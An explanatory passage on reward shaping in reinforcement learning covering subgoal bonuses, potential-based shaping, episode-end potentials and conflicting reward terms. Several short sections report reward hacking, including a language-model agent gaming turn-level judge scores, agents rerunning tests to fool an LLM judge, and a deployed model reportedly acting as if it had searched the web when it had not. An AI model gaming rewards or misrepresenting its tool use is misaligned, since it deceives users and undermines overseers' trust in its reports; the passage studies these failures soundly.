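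Sometimes an error in detecting a subgoal lets an agent collect the reward repeatedly. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens it had not seen before, to encourage exploration. The agent stayed in the starting town looking at animated water and flowers, because the detector kept counting the moving pictures as new screens. The animation never stopped, so the agent could keep collecting rewards there. Whidden fixed this by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new.

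### Paying for each subgoal once

The usual fix for loops is to reward each subgoal at most once per episode. The designer keeps a flag for each subgoal, gives the reward b_i only while flag i is off, and then switches the flag on. The agent therefore cannot get more than b_1 + b_2 + … + b_n from the subgoals in one episode. In the grid with the droppable key, dropping the key and picking it up again adds nothing to the return, so the agent heads for the door.

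The agent needs to see the flags, because they are part of the state. Without them, an agent in front of a key on the floor would sometimes get a reward of 2 for picking it up and sometimes nothing, with no way to know which to expect. A Q-learning agent would settle on an estimate in between, which is too low for the first pickup and too high for later ones, so it might keep going back to the key.

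Recording which subgoals the agent has reached also adds states to the task. Ten subgoals that can be reached in any order have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of reached and unreached, and in the worst case the agent has to learn separate values for each. If the order is fixed, there are only 11 possibilities, from none reached to all ten. Often the environment's state already includes this record. In the single-path maze of Zhai and colleagues, a blue circle marks each square that carries a reward and disappears when the agent gets there.

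A reward for progress needs a slightly different record. The bicycle's designers could have rewarded the agent only for getting closer to the goal than at any earlier point in the episode, and the StarCraft designers could have rewarded only damage that brought an enemy unit below its previous lowest level. Either rule requires storing one number per bicycle or enemy unit, and a second lap or a second round of shield damage would earn nothing. Potential-based shaping, which Klassen's example illustrates, needs no record. If a step back also carries a penalty of 3, going forward and back again loses 2 overall, so the agent no longer gains by shuttling.

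Giving a subgoal reward only once limits how much the agent can gain from it, but does not remove every problem. The agent can still take a longer route to collect the reward if the reward is larger than what it loses by finishing later, which is also why it can get stuck in a loop. Detector errors can also still teach the wrong behavior. If flipping the brick switches on the flag for grasping, the arm gets one false reward and then nothing when it lifts the brick properly, so it still learns to flip bricks.

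### Recent cases in language models

Researchers now use intermediate rewards to train language models that work through a task over many turns, calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor. The detector is often a second language model that reads what the first one has done.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a clear case of an agent gaining intermediate reward at the expense of the task. The agent edited videos and received a reward for the finished edit. In one version of the training, a judge also scored its individual turns, which encouraged it to inspect the footage, reason and reflect on its work. These scores kept rising, but the reward for finished edits fell after the 30th training update. The agent did worse on all but one type of task than an agent trained only on the reward for finished edits.

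The paper suggests that the agent may have overused the rewarded behaviours and run out of its limited number of interactions. If so, it was looping until it reached a step limit. Gradually reducing the weight of the turn scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. This gave the agent guidance early in training, then made it rely on the result. However, agents trained this way reasoned at greater length and reflected more often than those with a fixed weight, so too much reasoning and reflection can hardly be the whole explanation.

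*OpenReward* (2025) trains a model to judge long pieces of work, using tools to gather evidence before it decides. The model is rewarded for using the tools only if its final judgment is correct. It searched too much without that condition, and too little when only the final judgment was rewarded. Making subgoal rewards depend on success means that an agent gets nothing for looping until time runs out, but it can still loop first and succeed afterwards. The condition would also be a poor choice for the key-door-exit grid, because an agent early in training would almost never receive the key reward that is supposed to help it get started.

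Faulty detectors have also affected deployed models. In a passage reposted by a forum user, Jayjader, OpenAI describes a habit of GPT-5.1 that staff called "Calculator Hacking". A training bug had rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and the model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI says this habit made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release.

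*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) addresses a similar weakness in training agents to fix software. One of its intermediate rewards is for repeatedly trying a fix and testing it again, and a language model helps judge whether the agent has done so. An agent can mislead the model by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. *Lean4AgenticRL* therefore adds automatic checks for suspicious patterns, such as consecutive repetition and commands that do nothing. Each step gets −1 if it breaks one of these rules and 0 otherwise, so the agent cannot collect extra reward from the checks themselves. The paper claims that the checks largely prevent most common tricks, but they catch only the patterns on the list, so new tricks could still work.

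## Can subgoals be rewarded without changing the best policy?

Potential-based shaping needs no list of tricks to look out for, because it restricts the form of the added reward so that no policy can earn more from it than any other. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), its potential, and on every step from s to s' adds

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the original reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Every policy that is best with the added reward is also best without it, and vice versa. (Klassen's row of states comes from a set of slides about their paper.)

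In the grid where the agent can drop the key, the potential could be 2 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, picking up the key then gives a reward of 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, and dropping it gives 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2. The drop comes one step later, so at the time of the pickup it is worth 0.9 × −2 = −1.8, which exactly cancels the gain. Repeating this loop forever therefore has a return of zero, compared with 9.5 under a plain bonus of 2 per pickup.

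On the 14-step route to the exit, the designer might set the potential to 2 once the agent has the key, 4 once the door is open, and 0 at the start and at the exit. The added rewards are then:

| Event | Step | Plain bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the key | 1–4 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks up the key | 5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Carries the key to the door | 6–8 | 0 | −0.2 per step |
| Opens the door | 9 | 2 | 1.6 |
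| Walks to the exit | 10–13 | 0 | −0.4 per step |
| Reaches the exit | 14 | 0 | −4 |
| Discounted total | | 2.2 | 0 |

The small negative rewards come from discounting. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) splits the shaping reward into two parts:

F(s, s') = [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s')

The part in brackets rewards progress. The rest is a penalty that a plain bonus doesn't have. It applies to every step that ends in a state with positive potential. Here it is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 when the agent has the key and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 when the door is open.

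The agent cannot avoid the −4 at the exit by waiting. If it stands in front of the exit forever, it loses 0.4 per step, and the discounted sum of those losses is 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4. Because it loses the same amount either way, the −4 gives it no reason to wait, and it gets the 10 only if it reaches the exit.

### Why the theorem holds

Write Q\*(s, a) for the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

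Q\*(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, s') + γ max over a' of Q\*(s', a') ]

where E averages over the possible next states. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the brackets:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max over a' of (Q\*(s', a') − Φ(s')) ]

The terms γΦ(s') − Φ(s) are the shaping reward. If Q'(s, a) stands for Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s), the line becomes

Q'(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, s') + F(s, s') + γ max over a' of Q'(s', a') ]

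which is the Bellman equation for the task with shaping. Q' therefore gives the optimal values for that task. Shaping has lowered the value of every action in s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action is still the best. Klassen points out that the same identity holds for the values of any policy, not just the optimal one. A nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is therefore nearly optimal for the original task too.

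Adding up the shaping rewards over an episode of N steps gives another view of the result:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. In a task that never ends, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping then adds −Φ(s₀) to every policy's return, regardless of the route or the number of loops. The bicycle agent would have gained nothing by circling its starting point, because the penalty for riding away would have cancelled the reward for riding back.

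Bahrpeyma cautions that the agent can still earn reward on individual steps of a loop. If γ is 0.9 and the agent stands still in a state with a potential of −10, it gets 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 on every step, or a discounted total of 10 if it never moves. But it would get the same total by walking to a state with a potential of zero and staying there, so standing still gives it no advantage.

### When other bonuses are safe

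Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which is easy to overstate. If an added reward does not have the potential-based form, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look best. It need not do so in every environment. (The theorem also allows the designer to multiply all the original rewards by a positive number, which never changes the best policy.)

The plain bonus of 2 for the key and the door doesn't have the potential-based form, but it is harmless in the original grid because the agent collects each bonus exactly once on every route. It becomes harmful if the agent can drop the key. A designer therefore needs to know how the environment works to use a plain bonus safely, but not to use a potential.

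*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. This set always includes potential-based changes, and which other changes it includes depends on the task.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time bonus can change which route the agent prefers. Suppose the exit is 14 steps away and gives a reward of 10, while an 18-step route to it passes an optional flag at the 6th step. With γ = 0.9 and a one-time bonus of 2 for the flag, the longer route has a return of 1.18 + 1.67 = 2.85, against 2.54 for the direct one, so the agent takes the detour. If the designer replaces the bonus with potential-based shaping, and sets the potential to 2 after the flag and to 0 before it and at the exit, shaping adds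 nothing to either route's return. The longer route then has a return of only 1.67, so the agent goes straight to the exit.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of conversion to bonuses that encourage exploration. In tests on MiniGrid's *Door Key* puzzle and a cliff-walking task, the converted bonuses kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes sped up training.

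According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that an earlier method for converting arbitrary advice into potential-based form could change the optimal policy after all. They proposed reducing the added reward to zero during training, so that the agent finishes training on the original task.

### Four flags in a fixed order

Ng, Harada and Russell applied their theorem to subgoals in a grid where the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Every step costs 1, and there is no discounting. The state includes the number of flags the agent has collected so far, n, and the potential is

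Φ(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

where t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal. The four flags divide the task into five legs. An agent with n flags has between 4 − n and 5 − n legs left, depending on how far it is through the current one, and the 0.5 in the formula splits the difference. With t = 40, the potentials are:

| Progress | Potential | Shaping reward on getting there |
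|---|---|---|
| No flags | −36 | – |
| 1 flag | −28 | 8 |
| 2 flags | −20 | 8 |
| 3 flags | −12 | 8 |
| 4 flags | −4 | 8 |
| Goal | 0 | 4 |

Without discounting, the shaping reward is zero on all other steps, so the agent gets exactly what it would get from one-time bonuses of 8 per flag and 4 for the goal. The designer can use the formula to decide how large the bonuses should be. Each leg should take about 8 steps, so the agent loses about 8 in reward along the way, and the bonus for the flag at the end offsets that loss.

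With γ = 0.99, the same potentials would produce a different reward. An agent that stays at a negative potential receives a reward at each step instead of a penalty, so an agent with no flags would get 0.01 × 36 = 0.36 for every step it wandered. That would not change the best policy, but it could mislead an agent early in training.

The formula is a rough estimate of each state's optimal value, which is the ideal potential. If Φ exactly equaled the optimal values, the shaped value of every state would be zero. The best action would then have an expected reward of zero and every worse action a negative one, so the agent would need to look only one step ahead. Ng, Harada and Russell compared agents without shaping, agents using the formula above, and agents using a more finely tuned estimate. Klassen concludes from the paper that thinking in terms of potentials can help designers find useful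 shaping rewards.

### Leftover potential at the end of an episode

When an episode stops after N steps, the sum of the shaping rewards still contains γ^N Φ(s_N). The agent can influence this term because its actions affect where the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows the damage with two final states. One pays 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other pays nothing and has a potential of 1,000. An agent one step away from both, in a state with a potential of zero, compares

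100 + γ × 10 with γ × 1,000

and prefers the worthless ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

His remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, even if it ends because the agent has run out of steps. The same state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another episode. In earlier work, Grześ had suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, but that only moves the problem back a step, because the agent keeps the potential of the state before the final one.

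If the designer forgot this correction in the key-door-exit grid without discounting, an agent that opened the door and then waited for the step limit would keep its potential of 4, in effect a plain bonus for the key and the door.

Leftover potential also causes problems when several agents learn together. Grześ describes a two-step game in which two agents can end up with 10, 9 or −10. A large potential on the −10 ending creates a new equilibrium there, where neither agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

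Episode endings also explain why the survival reward in Pac-Man did so much harm. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to giving every state the potential c / (γ − 1). This would not change the best policy in a game that never ended. But Pac-Man games end, so the survival reward makes longer games worth more.

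### Shaping as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that a designer can get the same effect without adding rewards, by changing the initial Q-values. It compared a Q-learning agent that receives the shaping reward and starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) to one that receives only the original reward and starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

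After a step, Q-learning changes an estimate in proportion to its error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it found. For the agent with shaping, the error is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max over a' of Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

The other agent's estimates are higher by Φ in every state, so its error is

r + γ max over a' of (Q(s', a') + Φ(s')) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s))

The two expressions are equal, so if both agents have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts and always differ by exactly Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best. Wiewiora's result covers agents that choose by comparing the estimates for different actions, as nearly all do, including those that sometimes explore at random.

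A subgoal potential is thus a first guess about how good each state is, and experience gradually overwrites it. For an agent that keeps its estimates in a table, Wiewiora recommends simply writing the guess into the table. Shaping may still be useful in tasks with continuous states, and it is often easier than setting the initial estimates of a neural network. (If the potential itself changes during training, the best policies stay the same but the equivalence no longer holds.)

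The equivalence also means that a bad potential is as harmful as bad initial estimates. Wiewiora notes that initial estimates that are too low can make the search for the goal exponentially long. When actions have deterministic outcomes, high initial estimates prevent this in the same way as the step penalty that Koenig and Simmons analysed.

### A perfect potential can still teach slowly

Müller and Kudenko tested the best possible potential, the true optimal values, on a 25-by-25 grid where the agent had to cross from one corner to the other. With this potential, every optimal move had a shaped reward of zero, and every other move had a negative shaped reward. Agents whose estimates started at zero learned quickly, although their performance took a long time to settle. Agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps.

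If an agent's value estimates start at 1, even the best move turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try all the others, possibly several times. If they start at −1, the agent may find that a slightly bad move turns out better than estimated and keep repeating it. The optimal policy was the same in every case, but the agents did not reach it in the time they had.

Discounting can also make the shaping reward negative for small steps forward. If a state has a potential of 50 and γ is 0.99, a step that raises the potential by less than about 0.5 has a negative shaping reward, because discounting takes away more than the step adds. Subgoal potentials are constant between subgoals, so every step from the key to the door has a negative shaping reward, even when the agent walks straight there.

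Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. This shifts the reward for each ordinary step and can make up for badly chosen initial estimates without changing the order of the states. But it also changes the reward for ending the episode, sometimes by a lot, so the agent may rush towards any ending or avoid all of them.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* describes a navigation task where stepping into lava ends the episode but earns a misleadingly large shaping reward. The potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, based on straight-line distance. Halfway there, a step forward earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12. Stepping into the lava earns 0.5, because the episode ends and the potential jumps from −0.5 to 0.

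Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent reaches the goal or dies, so a fully trained agent will still avoid the lava. An agent that has never reached the goal in training has much less reason to avoid it. If the designer raises all the non-final potentials by 1, the shaping reward for stepping into the lava becomes −0.5, but the shaping reward for reaching the goal also falls by 1, and the reward for every other step falls by 1 − γ.

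### Subgoals from volunteers

All these potentials came from researchers who understood the theory. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, asked other people for subgoals and turned those subgoals into potentials. Their formula is Φ = η × c, where c is the number of subgoals the agent has reached in the right order and η is a number the designer picks.

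Ten participants, half of them computer science graduate students, each marked two subgoals on a map for two navigation tasks. The agent had to cross four rooms joined by hallways in one task and steer a ball around obstacles in the other. Five more participants, all amateurs in computer science, described in writing how to teach a robot arm to pick up a box and move it, as if teaching a child. All five named the same subgoals, which were to get to where the arm can grasp the box and then grasp it.

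Okudo and Yamada compared these subgoals with randomly chosen ones and with no shaping. They also tried a naive potential, which was η at a subgoal and zero everywhere else. The table shows the average amount of training that agents needed to reach a given standard, in episodes for the navigation tasks and in longer blocks of training, called epochs, for the robot arm:

| Task and standard | Participants' subgoals | Random subgoals | No shaping | Naive potential |
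|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, goal within 50 steps | 35.9 | 37.7 | 53.9 | 376 |
| Ball, goal within 1,000 steps | 63.7 | 72.4 | 101 | 92.0 |
| Robot arm, 60% success | 75.1 | 175 | 110 | 189 |

The participants' subgoals have the best average in each row, but their advantage over no shaping is statistically significant only in the ball task, and their advantage over random subgoals only for the robot arm, at the 60% standard. In the four rooms, the only significant differences are between the naive potential and everything else.

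Random subgoals probably did well in the navigation tasks because many of them happened to be useful. Okudo and Yamada estimate that about 65% of random states in the four rooms lie on an optimal route, compared with about 20% in the ball task and none in the robot arm task. The study is therefore better evidence that rewarding ordered progress can help than that people choose subgoals well.

The naive potential did badly even though it has the form the theorem requires. An agent gets γη for arriving at a subgoal and loses η as soon as it leaves, so it has an immediate reason to avoid the subgoal or remain there. In the four rooms, agents trained this way took 552 steps on average at the end of training, compared with 19 for agents with the participants' subgoals, but the results varied so much between runs that the paper reports no significant difference in final performance. The ordered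 version avoids the problem because the agent keeps its potential after it leaves the subgoal.

Okudo and Yamada's published algorithm doesn't reset the potential to zero at the end of an episode, so it doesn't meet Grześ's condition. This probably matters little in the navigation tasks, since the leftover potential for two subgoals is only about 2% of the goal reward.

The choice of η mattered more. Okudo and Yamada tried several values for each task, and in both navigation tasks the best was a hundredth of the goal reward (0.01 for a goal worth 1, and 100 for a goal worth 10,000). In the four-rooms task, an η of 1 made learning worse. With a proper reset at the end of each episode, no value of η could change the best policy, but the designer would still have to find one that helps the agent learn.

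## What happens when subgoals conflict?

Potential-based rewards do not change the optimal policy, but many designers use plain bonuses, which can lead the agent away from it. If a subgoal conflicts with the final goal, the designer knows that the final goal should take priority, because the subgoal was only meant to help achieve it. But she may never have decided how to trade off two subgoals that conflict with each other.

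### A subgoal against the final goal

A subgoal can compete with the final goal. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, and not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because the program might find a way to take pieces even if that meant losing the game. Chess players often count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and the queen as 9. Suppose a designer used these numbers as rewards, added 10 for a win and did not discount. A program that took a queen and a rook and then lost would have a return of 14, while one that won without taking anything would have 10.

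Taking pieces usually does help a player to win, which is why the subgoal is tempting. Sutton and Barto's general rule is that the reward should specify what the agent has to achieve, not how. A designer who has some idea of how can put it into the initial policy or the initial value estimates instead. (By Wiewiora's equivalence, potential-based shaping is one way of following this advice.)

As in the example of the optional flag, a subgoal can also lengthen the agent's route without making it fail. Suppose the goal is worth 10 and lies 5 steps away, and γ is 0.95. A 9-step route to the same goal passes a subgoal at step 3 that pays a one-time bonus of 3. The two returns are

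direct route: 0.95⁴ × 10 ≈ 8.15

longer route: 0.95² × 3 + 0.95⁸ × 10 ≈ 2.71 + 6.63 = 9.34

so the agent takes the longer route. In general, if the goal is D steps away and pays B, and a detour adds x steps and pays b at step m, the detour wins when

b > γ^(D−m) × (1 − γ^x) × B

Here the threshold is about 1.67. With γ = 0.99 it would be about 0.39, because an agent that discounts less loses less by arriving late.

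More computation can cause the detour rather than prevent it. In value iteration, the start has a value of 8.15 after five sweeps, all from the direct route. It reaches its full value of 9.34 only after nine sweeps, when the value of the goal has spread back along the entire longer route. An agent therefore goes straight to the goal if it stops computing after six sweeps, but takes the detour if it continues to ten.

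### Several routes to the same exit

The theorem about the longest gap between subgoals assumed that every route passes the same subgoals in the same order, so the agent had no detour to take. Zhai and colleagues also studied tasks where different routes pass different one-way subgoals. In these tasks, an agent that uses fewer sweeps may miss the shortest path. In their illustration, an agent that stops after one or two sweeps reaches the goal by always going to the nearest next subgoal. With more sweeps and suitable rewards, it finds the shorter route.

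Their main theorem for this setting gives conditions under which the agent heads for the nearest subgoal it can reach directly. It covers states from which every route to the goal passes at least one more subgoal. The agent then needs only as many sweeps as there are steps to that nearest subgoal. The conditions involve the ratio of the goal reward B to the subgoal reward b, and the minimum spacing h, which is the smallest number of steps between two subgoals or between a subgoal and the goal:

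| Condition on γ and h | Ratio B/b must be above | Ratio B/b must be below |
|---|---|---|
| γ + γ^h ≤ 1 | 0 | 1 / (1 − γ^h) |
| γ + γ^h > 1 | 1 / (1 − γ^h) | (1 − γ) / γ^(1+h) |

No ratio can satisfy the bottom row. Its lower limit is below its upper limit only if γ^(1+h) < (1 − γ)(1 − γ^h), which simplifies to γ + γ^h < 1, the opposite of the row's condition. With γ = 0.9 and h = 5, for example, the ratio would have to be above 2.44 and below 0.19. The error is also in the journal version by Zhai, Baek and colleagues, which has the same limits, and the proof contains the same reversed inequality.

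The rest of the proof doesn't depend on the reversed inequality and appears to hold when γ + γ^h is below 1. In that case, the corrected theorem allows ratios of goal reward to subgoal reward up to (1 − γ)/γ^(1+h). It guarantees nothing when γ + γ^h is above 1. With γ = 0.9, the subgoals must be at least 22 steps apart for the theorem to apply. If the goal reward is five times the subgoal reward, as in the key-and-door grids, they must be at least 37 steps apart, much further than in any of those grids.

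The theorem therefore doesn't explain the paper's own experiments. Zhai and colleagues say that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that agents can succeed under broader ones. One reason they can is that an agent with accurate values eventually runs out of one-way subgoals worth collecting, leaving only the goal.

Another theorem covers states from which the agent can reach the goal without passing a subgoal. If the goal is not much further away than the nearest subgoal, the agent takes the shortest path to the goal. With γ = 0.9, a goal reward of 10, subgoal rewards of 2 and a minimum spacing of 4 steps, the goal can be at most one step further away for the theorem to apply. Raising the goal reward to 1,000 increases this limit to two steps.

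To measure the trade-off, Zhai and colleagues used a MiniGrid maze with three routes to the exit. The shortest takes 12 steps and has the fewest locked doors, while the longest has at least three. Every key and every door paid 2. They trained one set of Q-learning agents with a reward of 10 for the exit and another with 1,000, using a discount factor of 0.9. Each row gives the results for 100 agents:

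| Training episodes | Successes, exit worth 10 | Average steps | Average subgoal reward | Successes, exit worth 1,000 | Average steps | Average subgoal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64 | 95.5 | 11.3 | 71 | 84.4 | 11.1 |
| 150 | 99 | 24.7 | 11.2 | 100 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| 350 | 100 | 22.7 | 11.1 | 100 | 20.9 | 10.1 |
| 750 | 100 | 22.9 | 11.2 | 100 | 19.4 | 9.2 |
| 1,550 | 100 | 23.4 | 11.6 | 100 | 13.0 | 5.5 |
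| 3,150 | 100 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 100 | 12.2 | 4.5 |

When the exit was worth 10, more training eventually made the route longer. The agents averaged 22.7 steps after 350 episodes, but after 3,150 every agent took 24 steps and collected six subgoal rewards. When the exit was worth 1,000, nearly all the agents ended up on the 12-step route.

The difference comes from discounting. Reaching a 10-point exit 12 steps later lowers its value at the start by about 2.25 points, while the longer route offers roughly 8 more points in subgoal rewards, before discounting. For a 1,000-point exit, the same delay lowers the value by about 225 points, far more than all the key and door rewards combined.

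The larger exit reward did not slow the agents down at first, since all 100 reached the exit after 150 episodes. Finding the shortest route took about 20 times as long. The experiment did not include agents without subgoal rewards, so it doesn't show whether such agents would have found that route sooner. DQN, A2C and PPO also produced shorter routes with the large exit reward than with the small one.

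### One subgoal against another

In a crafting game, an agent might have to cut wood, use it to build a table, and then make tools at the table. Suppose the designer gives a reward of w for every step on which the agent holds wood, and a one-time reward of t for building the table. Building the table uses up the wood.

Take an agent that has wood and is ready to build, with γ = 0.95. If it builds, it gets t and the payments for wood stop. If it keeps the wood forever, it gets

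w + 0.95w + 0.95²w + … = 20w

so it builds only if t is more than 20 times w. With t = 10 and w = 1, it hoards the wood. With t = 10 and w = 0.1, it builds the table. (Later rewards for making tools would favour building, but a new agent knows nothing about them yet.)

The right weights also depend on the map. If the agent can fetch new wood and misses only ten steps of rewards, building reduces its return by about 8w instead of 20w. With t = 10 and w = 1, it now builds. A designer who tested these weights in a forest would see the agent build tables, but an agent trained with the same weights on a map with no trees left would hoard its wood.

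Rewarding the agent for the wood only once, when it picks the wood up, removes this conflict because building no longer lowers its reward. Subgoals can still compete for the same material. If the last piece of wood can become either a table with a reward of 3 or a torch with a reward of 4, an agent that knows of no other rewards makes the torch, even if it needs the table for everything that follows.

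A set of n subgoals has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict, so 3 subgoals have 3 pairs, 10 have 45 and 20 have 190. Many pairs never conflict. In the key-door-exit grid, for example, getting the key only helps with the door. But the designer has to consider each pair to know that it is harmless, and conflicts can involve more than two subgoals.

She also has only n weights to set all these trade-offs. If she decides that a table is worth ten pieces of wood and a pickaxe is worth three tables, then a pickaxe is worth thirty pieces of wood, whether or not she meant that. She cannot correct one rate without changing others.

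### Progress against collisions

Driving has many such trade-offs, and mistakes in them are easier to recognise than in a crafting game. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving, and examined ten of them closely. Their list of eight attributes that a driving reward should probably cover includes progress, collisions, fuel, obeying the law and the passengers' experience, so there are 28 pairs of attributes that could conflict.

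For nine of the ten reward functions, they could estimate the return of three trips. In one the car stays parked, in another it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the last it reaches its destination. They did not discount the rewards. Here are four of the nine, three of them from CARLA, an open driving simulator:

| Task | Payment for progress | Penalty for a crash | Stays parked | Crashes halfway | Arrives |
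|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in CARLA | 1 per metre | 0.00002 | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout in CARLA | Up to 5 every tenth of a second | 10 | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Town driving in CARLA, another design | Speed in km/h every tenth of a second | 100 for hitting a vehicle | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Crossing an intersection | 1 for arriving, −0.01 per step | 10 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |

(The returns also include smaller terms, such as penalties for leaving the lane.)

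Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher return than staying parked. In the roundabout task, about a fifth of a second of driving earns enough reward to offset the crash penalty. Arriving safely still has the highest return in every row, so an agent that can drive safely has a reason to. An agent that can't must choose between risking a crash and staying parked, and the weights affect that choice.

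The other two reward functions did rank the crash below staying parked, so Knox and colleagues asked how often the car could crash under each before staying parked had the higher expected return. In the intersection task, driving has the higher expected return if the car completes more than about five crossings per crash. Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving has the higher expected return unless the car crashes more than about once per kilometre. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

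All seven were research projects, and one was a racing video game, where Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards shouldn't apply. The estimates also rest on assumptions about speeds and distances, but the gaps are so large that different assumptions would probably not change the overall conclusion.

In some of the reviewed rewards, pieces of driving advice also conflict with each other. One reward gives 0.5 for overtaking a vehicle and subtracts 0.25 for every lane change. If the car pulls out, overtakes and returns to its lane, these terms add up to zero, so only the separate reward for speed can make overtaking worthwhile. In the racing game, the reward fell as the car moved away from the middle of the track. The researchers acknowledged that this was part of the reason their cars did not find the best line.

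The weights mostly came from trial and error. Researchers behind eight of the publications described their reward design to Knox and colleagues, and all of them had adjusted the weights or the list of attributes until the agent drove acceptably. Trial and error can catch an obvious loop, but it fits the weights to one learning algorithm, one set of test conditions and one length of training. The length matters in the maze with three routes, where the agents with the 10-point exit took slightly shorter routes after 350 episodes than after 3,150.

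Even well-chosen weights can't express every preference if the reward is a weighted sum. If a taxi earns reward in proportion to how much of the route it covers, one that always stops halfway has the same expected return as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the taxi that cancels. The same difficulty arises when success requires both reaching the destination and avoiding a collision, because in a sum, enough reward for one can offset failure at the other.

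One suggestion is to express every reward term in money, so that the terms add up without separate weights. The US Department of Transportation already values reductions in small risks of death this way, at a rate of $11.6 million per life as of 2020. Money suits outcomes that people care about in themselves, but it is much less useful for hints such as keeping to the middle of the lane or holding a piece of wood, because people would pay for those only as a means to something else.

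### Fading the subgoal rewards out

A designer can fade out a bonus that is only a hint, like the turn scores in the video-editing experiment. In the 9-step detour, suppose the bonus falls steadily from 3 to 0 over 1,000 episodes. It drops below the threshold of 1.67 after about 440 episodes, and from then on the direct route has the higher return.

After the subgoal bonuses are removed, the agent's estimates for the longer route still include them. If the agent rarely explores by that stage, it may not try the direct route often enough to correct those estimates. The designer also has to choose when to remove the bonuses, because the agent may not have learned to reach the goal if they disappear too early, and it has little time to unlearn the detour if they disappear late.

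Knox and colleagues propose a similar schedule for collisions, but with a penalty that grows. A heavy penalty at the start could teach an agent that still drives badly not to move at all, so they suggest starting with a light one and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Once the schedule ends, the agent learns from the intended reward and the best policies are the intended ones, though the designer still has to decide what the true penalty is.

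### Keeping them small

Keeping subgoal rewards small can prevent detours as well as loops, as it did in the maze when the exit was worth 1,000. But as with loops, how small they must be depends on the distance to the goal. If the goal in the detour example were 100 steps away instead of 5, and the detour still added 4 steps, the threshold would fall from 1.67 to about 0.013, roughly a thousandth of the goal reward. In exact value iteration, even a tiny reward guides the agent, but a learner with noisy estimates could easily miss it.

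Shrinking all the subgoal rewards by the same factor also doesn't resolve conflicts between them. The agent with the wood still compares t with 20w, and dividing both by 100 doesn't change which is larger. It does make the reward for the final goal larger relative to the subgoal rewards, which helps once the agent has learned that building the table leads to the final goal.

### Keeping several scores

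The designer can keep a separate return for each objective and combine them after training, instead of adding everything into one number from the start. Knox and colleagues point out that this suits attributes whose importance changes, such as the cost of fuel. Many algorithms of this kind evaluate a set of policies, so if the price of fuel rises, the designer can change the weight on fuel cost and pick another policy without further training.

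This lets the designer see what each choice of weights would lead to before making it. The designer must still choose, because the car can follow only one policy at a time. With many objectives, there may also be a great many policies to choose from, since a policy is ruled out only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

Separate scores also work poorly when subgoals are only hints. In the detour example, the direct route scores 8.15 for the goal and 0 for the bonus, while the detour scores 6.63 and 2.71. Neither route beats the other on both scores, so the detour still counts as a reasonable option. The designer would reject it, but only because she knows that the bonus has no value in itself.

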